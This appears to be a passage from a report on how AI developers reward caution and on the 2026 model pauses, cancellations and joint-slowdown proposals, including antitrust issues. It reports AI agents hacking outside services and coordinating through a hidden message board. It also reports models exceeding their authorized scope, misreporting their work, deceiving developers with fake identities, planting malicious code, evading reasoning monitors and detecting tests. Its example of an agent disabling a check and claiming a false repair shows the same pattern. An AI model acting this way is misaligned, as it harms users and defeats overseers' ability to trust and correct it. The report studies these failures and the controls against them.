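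Two months later, Boeing raised the weight of safety and quality to 60% in bonuses at its commercial airplane division. After the accident, the American aviation regulator had limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month, and in October 2025 it raised the limit to 42. The higher limit suggests that manufacturing improved, but Boeing had also replaced its chief executive and faced many more inspections, so we can't tell how much the bonuses contributed.

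### Taking pay back from bankers

Before 2008, many bankers collected bonuses on loans and trades that later failed. International standards agreed in 2009 called for banks to hold back 40% to 60% of senior executives' bonuses for at least three years. Since 2015, Britain has also required banks to be able to take back bonuses for seven years after awarding them.

*Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) found that British banks became less risky after the pay rules, but more of their chief executives left. This is some of the best evidence that delayed pay changes behavior, although regulators were tightening other rules on banks in the same years. In the theoretical model in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022), moderate delays can lead managers to take more care over risk, but very long ones backfire,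 partly because the bank adjusts the rest of the pay contract.

The American bank Wells Fargo illustrates both the multitasking problem and the limits of clawbacks. It set aggressive sales targets for its branch staff, who opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank had the power to recover pay while the abuse was going on, but it took back more than $130 million from two executives only after the scandal became public. A clawback deters people only if they expect the company to discover misconduct and take back their pay.

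Clawbacks can also push misconduct into forms they don't cover. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu, 2015) studied American companies that adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts. Managers manipulated the accounts less but did more to raise profits by changing the business itself, such as by cutting research spending.

An AI developer would have to choose what triggers a clawback. Harm may take years to appear, and it may never be traceable to one decision. Sharma suggests that boards set clear consequences for managers who bypass a safeguard without authority. A company can establish within days that a manager did this, whether or not anyone was hurt.

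### What AI developers pay for

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer is publicly known to tie pay to the safety of its AI models. Microsoft, which also builds models, comes closest, but it ties pay to security in general. Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, reports that Anthropic paid Amodei about $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, and describes no safety condition. Stock and options reward caution only to the extent that investors value it.

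Other companies have started to tie bonuses to AI, mostly to speed up its use. *AI in Incentive Plans*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a financial company that rewards milestones in AI governance as well as in adoption and deployment. Of the public companies it identified, 28% handled AI through individual performance reviews rather than formal measures. This avoids rewarding a bad measure, but makes it hard for outsiders to see whether caution affected bonuses.

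### When a safety bonus buys silence

The easiest way to pay people for safety is to reward a low number of reported accidents, but people can lower that number by not reporting accidents. *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (Pransky et al., 1999) surveyed industrial workers and found that more than 85% had work-related symptoms, but fewer than 5% had officially reported an injury or illness. Some workers feared reprisals, and managers who wanted a record of zero injuries had made reporting harder.

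Even when incidents are counted honestly, bonuses based on the count can reward executives after a disaster. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, killing 11 people. Its owner, Transocean, still gave its executives safety bonuses for that year, which it called the best for safety in its history. The bonus formula relied largely on the rate of recordable incidents, and one catastrophe adds little to such a rate. The executives gave the bonuses to the victims' families after a public outcry.

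Paying for caution could lead staff to improve whatever is measured without making the AI safer. If a developer pays a team for having few monitoring alerts, staff will dismiss alerts too readily or monitor less. If it pays for a high score on a safety test, they will train the model to pass that test. If it pays for each flaw found, testers may report one flaw as five.

A company can reduce such gaming by planting known faults in a system and counting how many the testers find. Suppose an outside group plants 20 faults, and the testers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If the real faults are as hard to find as the planted ones, the testers have found about three quarters of both, so there were about 40 real faults and about 10 remain. The company can then reward thoroughness rather than a clean report or a long one. However, nobody can plant an example of a danger they haven't thought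 of.

### Promotions, next jobs and computing power

Promotion can matter more than a bonus, since it affects pay for years. A company that promotes people for launches repeats the multitasking problem on a larger scale. Teller instead judges the experiment rather than its outcome, according to the notes to Jeremy Utley's *Episode 7*, a podcast interview with him. By that standard, an engineer who designs a good test and finds that a safety method fails has done as well as one whose method works. The company has to record negative results where colleagues will use them, or the engineer gets no credit and another team repeats the failure.

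A leader can also lose their team when a project is cancelled. If that loss is worth $250,000 to the leader in the earlier example, the reward for reporting must rise from $160,000 to $310,000. The increase is $150,000 rather than the full $250,000 because a leader who stays silent still has a 40% chance of losing the team when someone discovers the problem. Guaranteeing the next post is probably cheaper, and it also protects the rest of the team and removes one reason for escalation of commitment. X reuses parts of its ended projects, so people can continue some of their work. For example, technology from its balloons went into a project that sends data by laser.

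A developer can also move people and chips to safety work directly instead of relying on incentives. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan reports that they came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. The company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

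Unlike new hiring, these transfers take people away from capability research as well as adding them to safety work. They are large for the field. In March, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) said that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. But 100 people are about 2% of Anthropic's staff, and the announcement doesn't establish what they will achieve. The transferred staff also still hold shares that gain value when a new model sells well.

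Safety staff also need computing power, but neither Nolan nor Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, gives a figure for any moved along with the staff. OpenAI didn't keep its 20% promise. A better promise might guarantee a fixed number of chips each quarter, which the research managers can't take back when a launch is near. Even then, in Gan's race model, giving safety research a larger share without limiting speed leads developers to race harder, which offsets part of the benefit.

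## Delaying, pausing and cancelling models in practice

If incentives for caution work, some models should come out late or not at all. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or withheld several models in 2026. As far as is publicly known, the companies' own managers made all of these decisions, without an order from any government or court.

| Decision | Trigger | What went on | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
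| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The model's skill at exploiting software flaws | Use by staff and chosen partners | A safer version, released in June |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds back its largest run (announced in August) | The Hugging Face breach, then signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Customer products, smaller training runs, and research that met the new controls | New security requirements; the largest run restarted on August 28 |
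| Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks (disclosed around September 2) | Two incidents in which models took unauthorized actions | Other training | Not announced in advance |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September 28) | Worse results than its predecessor on two kinds of test | Work on the same base model | The release of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |
| Anthropic delays its next training run (November 30) | No single incident, according to Amodei | Safety and security work | A review of progress in January |

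### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release in April was the mildest of these decisions. The company gave up revenue from most customers, but its cybersecurity partners could use the model to find flaws before criminals had anything like it. The arrangement lasted until June, when Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

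In July Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the family, took unauthorized actions during a hacking test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic can't solve this problem by restricting customers.

### How OpenAI slowed down Astra

OpenAI's summer slowdown began with the breach of Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models had also broken into four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked the remaining jobs one by one before letting them resume.

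The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended the monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down, which was Astra, a model not involved in the breach. On the evening of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model. It told the White House voluntarily and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment research to the more secure environments, so the work most useful for ending the pause could restart early. Work on customer products continued throughout.

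We know little about what this cost. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the breach, but that doesn't include the engineers' time or the delayed research. Idle chips could cost more. If the paused runs used chips that cost $1 billion a year, two idle weeks would waste about $38 million. The loss would be smaller if OpenAI used those chips for something else.

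On August 18 OpenAI wrote that its largest run would wait until smaller ones had produced more evidence about the model's behavior and the safeguards. It restarted the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and that some smaller experiments were still on hold. Neither announcement gives the threshold for restarting, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence far exceeded it or barely met it.

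The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, first to a limited set of organizations and within days to paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the monitoring in its new safeguards might mistake customers' legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, including work unrelated to security.

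### Did the delay make Astra safer?

OpenAI's own tests suggest that it did. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the breach and added a honeypot, a tempting target that the model was not supposed to attack. With its usual safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after it in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the older model.

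Four weeks later the AI Security Institute published a less favorable result. Jackson reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in the institute's simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects.

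The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. This makes both sets of results harder to interpret, because such a model might avoid a honeypot it recognizes, or attack a target because it treats the target as fake. Robert Kirk, who leads this kind of testing at the institute, still found the behavior concerning, partly because Astra also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI had modeled its honeypot test on a failure it already knew about, so success on that test is weaker evidence of safety than success on an outsider's test would have been.

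### Anthropic's pause in the summer

In mid-August Anthropic insisted that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It did so because of two incidents reported in late July, including the one in the British test. The two statements may be compatible, since the first was about whether a pause would be necessary if Anthropic followed its safeguards. But Anthropic and OpenAI behaved more alike than it had seemed in August, when only OpenAI appeared to be slowing down.

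Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had kept treating its environment as a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. The company built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The tool can stop an escape even if nobody is awake to see the alert, though it may also end some harmless tasks. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

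Anthropic disclosed the pause only afterwards, so its rivals had no chance to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to a slow pace only because each can see what the other is doing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

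OpenAI again halted training of its latest models in late September, about a month after restarting its largest run, as reports of AI agents going rogue mounted. A second halt so soon may mean the August repairs were incomplete. It may also mean the company had become quicker to stop, which would be an improvement.

### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 The Wall Street Journal reported, and OpenAI confirmed, that the company had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

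Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorized and one of whether it reported its actions truthfully.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to repair a program that keeps failing an automatic check. Instead of editing the program, the agent might exceed its scope by switching off the check, or by using a password it has found to change another system. If it then reports that it has repaired the program, the user has no reason to look for the damage. People can often undo an unauthorized action if they know about it, so exceeding scope and misreporting are more dangerous together than separately.

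Andrea Baronchelli, one of the researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, added that such faults could grow when many agents work together, as they did in the Hugging Face breach. He also said that OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, also quoted there, said the company had not publicly explained what it meant by the two faults. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the model missed narrowly, as the company's phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests, without knowing the bar and the model's score.

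### What became of GPT-6.1 Astra

Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called this a delay, while The Wall Street Journal wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release. Both are partly right. OpenAI cancelled the planned release for good, but it kept the base model and said it would use it for future versions of GPT-6 while looking for ways to correct the faults. The expensive pre-training was therefore not wasted, though OpenAI lost its October launch and some of the work of turning the base model into that product.

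On November 17, seven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra. For customers, the cancellation amounted to a delay of two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. GPT-6.2 Astra probably uses the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, given OpenAI's stated plan and the version number, though neither proves it. Between the announcement and the safety report, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. The shared version number doesn't mean that Terra is the cancelled model renamed.

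It is harder to tell whether the new release fixed the faults. OpenAI compared both models with GPT-6 Astra, the last version it had released before them. The findings on GPT-6.2 Astra come from *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that quotes OpenAI's summary.

| Behavior | GPT-6.1 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within its authorized scope | Worse | Similar on most alignment tests, particularly those of agentic tasks |
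| Reporting its work truthfully | Worse | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |

The new model seems to have recovered on scope, if the agentic tests covered it. On truthful reporting, it was still worse than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. It may have improved enough over GPT-6.1 Astra to meet the standard, but OpenAI's summary doesn't compare the two, so we can't tell whether the model got better or the company accepted a fault like the one it had rejected in September.

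Other findings make the similar scores less reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models become more capable, and that a similar score therefore means safety is falling behind. OpenAI disclosed these problems and says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Those safeguards may catch an unauthorized action, but they don't make the model's reports more reliable.

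Barez warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the underlying problem. The best way to find out whether the problem remains would be to give GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra the same new tests, ideally run by outsiders, and publish both results.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

Reports of Anthropic's announcement on November 30 also disagreed. Nolan wrote of a delay of six weeks or more to the training of the company's next model, under a headline about the release. Johnson described a delay to the public release of the latest model and limits on its use by employees. Amodei's essay describes three separate decisions:

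- Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January.
- It had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard it wanted for them.
- It had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring.

The delay to pre-training is meant to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. Rumors had spread that weekend that the company had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, but Amodei called the delay proactive and said no safety or security incident had triggered it. If so, it differs from the summer pauses, which followed harm or unauthorized actions. Delaying a run before it starts also costs a developer less than pausing or cancelling it later.

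Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not tied that decision to a test result. The pause in general releases has a clearer condition because the company can measure how many dangerous requests its classifiers miss, though outsiders would need to know the standard to check whether Anthropic had met it.

### A 14-day wait before building the next model

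Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help train later ones. The wait gives staff time to look for faults that the model could pass on to its successors.

Amodei has proposed a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days as a general rule for significantly more powerful models. If a new model would normally start helping to build its successor at once, and the successor would be ready after 90 days, delaying all that work by 14 days would make the cycle about 16% longer. A delay of 60 to 90 days would make it 67% to 100% longer. The actual slowdown would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait.

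A two-week wait is probably long enough to find a fault that appears often, as the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra seem to have done, but it is less likely to reveal behavior that develops slowly. According to Forlini, OpenAI staff said in August that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach had worked together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. The trial could at least show Anthropic how much the wait delays research, which would be useful to know before choosing a longer one.

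### Shares, chip stocks and angry customers

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening after the November announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors reward caution. The stock had begun trading only that month, so there was little price history to compare the rise with. The announcement also included other news, such as the transfer of more than 100 employees to safety work. Some investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful.

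Chip stocks in Asia fell after OpenAI's halt in late September. Jackson takes this as a sign that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. But a chipmaker's share price doesn't measure what caution costs the developer. Developers that train less buy fewer chips, which saves them money but reduces the chipmaker's sales. The same delay could therefore raise a developer's value and lower its supplier's. OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded, so there was no daily price to compare.

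Some users said they would switch to Anthropic when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI had a replacement ready within weeks, so we could learn little about the effects of a six-month delay even from an accurate count of the customers who left. Researchers could get better evidence by tracking customers' spending after many such announcements and comparing each change in share price with the rest of the market that day.

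### Are these stops publicity?

Jackson expected some people to accuse OpenAI of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra to attract investors and public attention. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells customers how capable the model is, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. Nolan wrote in September that the two seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

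The charge of marketing fits some cases better than others. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra were exceptionally good at hacking, which is frightening and impressive, and security companies will pay for it. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, which are unattractive faults in a product for businesses, and OpenAI had to admit them the day before its developer conference. A newspaper also broke the story before the company confirmed it, which doesn't look like a planned campaign, though companies sometimes leak news on purpose. Jackson rejects the charge too, partly because many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous.

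Stopping work on a model can reduce risk even if it is also good publicity. The more important questions are whether the company gave up something valuable and whether outsiders can confirm that the work stopped. OpenAI clearly gave up a launch. Neither company has let outsiders verify a training pause by inspecting what its chips were doing.

### Should a company decide alone?

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to make it. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving well, its rivals may not. Barez also welcomed the decision and called for independent oversight. A reader of Jackson's article objected that a model's creator is the only one who can decide not to release it.

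The objection confuses the power to stop a release with the power to force one. Critics want someone other than the developer to be able to stop a release, even if the developer considers the model safe. Hardly anyone wants to make a developer release a model it considers unsafe. GPT-6 Astra is the better example of why critics want this check. OpenAI released it as its most aligned model to date, and within weeks a government institute had found more unsanctioned attacks than in earlier models. If an outside body had had that result before the launch, it could have asked for further repairs.

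Outside control also has problems. Developers know their models best and can stop a run within minutes, while an agency may need weeks. Barez also warned that companies could shape the rules for their own benefit. A sensible division would let the developer make emergency stops but require an outsider's agreement before it resumes the most dangerous work or releases the model, because the developer has the strongest financial reason to be lenient about restarting.

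### Steps of a sound stop

No single case of 2026 is a complete model for others to copy, but together they suggest a workable order:

1. Cut off whatever could do harm right away, before anyone has established the cause. OpenAI began with models that could run code or reach the internet.
2. Write down exactly what stops, what continues and who made the decision. Separate statements about training, staff use and public release would have prevented much of the confusion about Anthropic's announcement in November.
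3. Tell the people who may be affected, and any authority that can help them. A company can warn a victim quickly without publishing details that would help attackers.
4. Keep the safety research going under stricter controls. OpenAI moved this work to its secure environments first.
5. Set the conditions for resuming as test results, and treat any date as provisional. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, argued in August that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than fixing the length of a delay, Axios reported.
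6. Decide what happens to the model itself. If the company keeps the weights, it should specify who may use them and whether the next model may learn from their outputs.
7. Test the repair on tasks that the builders have never seen, preferably with outside testers, and publish the results for the failed model beside those for its replacement.
8. Restart with small runs and few users, and stop again if the fault returns. OpenAI let its research jobs resume one at a time and released GPT-6 Astra in stages, which gave it several chances to find a problem before the model reached everyone.

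## Agreements among competitors to slow down together

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone to delay models in 2026, while their rivals were free to carry on. If competitors agreed to slow down together, each would lose fewer customers by delaying, because customers couldn't get a newer model elsewhere in the meantime. In the earlier example of a repairable flaw, a developer that kept its customers would wait if it bore more than 22% of the harm, but one that lost some to a rival would wait only if it bore more than 56%.

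An agreement to slow down keeps a developer from losing customers only if it binds the rivals that would otherwise take them. It also has to limit something observable, such as a release date or the size of a training run, because nobody can tell whether a rival has kept a promise to be "responsible". Someone must be able to check that developers are complying, and a developer must lose more by breaking the agreement than it gains.

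### "We slow if you do"

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to slow down or race for the next six months. The table gives invented payoffs in millions of dollars, with A's first. These payoffs include each developer's own expected losses from accidents.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 300, 300 | 0, 400 |
| **A races** | 400, 0 | 100, 100 |

A earns $100 million more by racing than by slowing down, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and earn $100 million each, although each would earn $300 million if both slowed down.

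Now A promises to slow down if B does, and to race otherwise. If B believes this, it can no longer hope to make $400 million by racing while A slows down. It would get $300 million by slowing down and $100 million by racing, so it slows down. But B knows that once it has slowed down, A can gain $100 million by breaking the promise. The promise works only if A expects to lose more than that by breaking it. If A has a 40% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $250 million. The penalty could be a fine, a lost government contract or the end of a cooperation that A values.

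A conditional promise doesn't help in some other situations:

- B thinks the danger is small, so that racing together is worth $350 million to it. It then races whatever A promises.
- A third developer has promised nothing and takes so many customers that slowing down together is worth only $80 million to A and to B. Both then do better by racing.
- Both promise to slow down if the other does, and each waits for the other to begin. They keep their promises perfectly while racing. A common starting date, or a test result that stops both at once, would solve this.

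### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

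The clause addresses the end of a race, when a developer slightly behind has the most to gain from cutting back on testing. If that developer joins the leader, the leader no longer has to hurry to stay ahead of it. But the clause binds only OpenAI, so the leader doesn't have to slow down in return. OpenAI also judges whether a rival is close enough and careful enough for it to join.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race, and Anthropic describes itself as safety-conscious. But OpenAI could reply that Anthropic is not close enough to the goal or has the wrong values, and nobody outside the company has the standing to overrule it. Invoking the clause would also mean telling investors that OpenAI had lost the race.

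### What makes rivals willing to cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that would make competitors more willing to invest in safety together. Four correspond to numbers in the payoff table. Cooperation is more likely when it is worth more to both companies (the 300), when a company loses less by cooperating with a rival that doesn't (the 0), when it gains less by exploiting a cautious rival (the 400), and when racing is worse for both (the 100). The fifth factor is each company's trust that the other will cooperate.

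They recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals, working together on safety research, opening development to oversight and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. Developers have tried some of this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Such projects build trust and require little from the companies, but they don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. They change the numbers in the table only slightly, which may not be enough when the prize is as large as leadership in AI.

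### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a more definite scheme in *Coordinated pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyze the danger and put safeguards in place.
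5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

The third step makes the second practical, since the developer that finds the danger doesn't fall behind by reporting it. But it also gives a developer that is about to launch a reason to test less thoroughly, because a failed test would now stop the whole industry. A developer that is behind would welcome a failed test that stopped the leader. Both are reasons to have someone other than the developers run the tests.

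Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure enforces it. In the second, developers agree on when they will pause. In the third, one auditor tests every participant's models, and all participants pause if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Using a single auditor removes much of the temptation for developers to go easy on their own models, but a developer can still leave the scheme unless a contract or law requires it to stay.

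As far as the public record shows, nobody has used coordinated pausing. The closest case was in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training. But neither company's pause obliged the other to do anything, and Google and Meta, whose models compete for the same customers, had no part in either decision.

### Company heads ask for a joint slowdown

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) argued that developers must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face breach could take over the entire internet. He proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian states.

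Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the other leading developers had backed Amodei by that evening. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* that others in the industry resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

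David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect large companies from smaller rivals. His challenge is partly fair, because a company that believes what Amodei wrote has a reason to act at once. But Sacks overlooks the problem in the payoff table, where a company does worst if it slows down alone.

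More calls for coordination came on November 30. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards work before they cross each new threshold. Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Sacks objected that big developers can afford the fixed costs of such rules, but the many companies making small custom models can't. Applying the rules only above a certain size would address much of this objection, although small models that anyone can download and alter also carry risks.

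### The White House accord

Between these two rounds of appeals, on September 29, 2026, leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is about a page long, and its starting point is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*).

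Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
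3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that problems are fixed.

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the text contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

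Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks saw it as companies "accepting responsibility". The vice president defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. The best argument for the accord is its speed, because six companies that agree on little accepted outside audits within three weeks of Amodei's essay, and a law would have taken far longer. The first layer also covers training, not only release.

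Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". Two weeks earlier, Karpf had asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. There was more reason to ask on the day of the signing, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company that ignores its own staff can also ignore an auditor it has hired, especially since the accord doesn't require it to publish the auditor's findings. The accord also doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

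By December 2, VandeHei and Allen could point to no new laws or real enforcement. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, the kind of outside check the accord calls for. But Anthropic had promised this before the accord existed, and OpenAI had said it would follow, so little credit is due to the accord.

### When a joint delay breaks competition law

On September 21, 2026, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reported on an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, which may have harmed paying subscribers. Nine days earlier, Sacks had dared two of them to slow down.

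American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some outright, such as agreements among competitors to fix prices or cut output. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. An agreement to hold back new models resembles a cut in output, so it risks being condemned outright. A company that decides by itself to wait does not break this law, even if it has watched its rivals closely. Anyone suing would therefore need to show that the companies had an agreement, not just that they made similar public statements.

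| What developers do | Risk under American competition law |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to delay | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Low, because courts protect joint lobbying |
| They warn each other about a dangerous flaw | Usually low, if they leave out prices and business plans |
| They agree on a common safety test | Moderate; courts would probably weigh harms and benefits |
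| They agree to hold back their next models for three months | High |
| They obey a government order to wait | Low, because the government made the decision |

A safety motive is a weak defense against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, but the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. That ban concerned prices, so a court might be more lenient toward an agreement about safety tests. But authorities have also acted against agreements on the pace of technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and later settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust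 better than the law required. The carmakers were withholding a public benefit, while AI developers would be trying to prevent a public harm, but no court has decided whether that difference would make an agreement to slow down legal.

Even a public promise to slow down if competitors do carries some antitrust risk. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a printer of coupon inserts, told investors that the company would raise its prices but would return to a price war if its only rival didn't respond in kind. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an unlawful invitation to collude, and Valassis settled. An AI developer's promise would also depend on what its rivals do, though it would concern safety rather than prices.

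Antitrust law is more permissive about exchanges of safety information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The same reasoning should cover information about a new jailbreak, a testing method or a model's escape from its sandbox. It is much less likely to cover prices, launch dates or plans for the next training run, but rivals would most need to know each other's launch dates and training plans to keep a slow pace together.

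Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is true of better tests and embedded evaluators, which each company can adopt alone. Amodei was writing about limits on the rate of progress when he called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and in need of government support. That support could take several forms:

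- Congress could pass a narrow exemption. Gan suggests separating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless.
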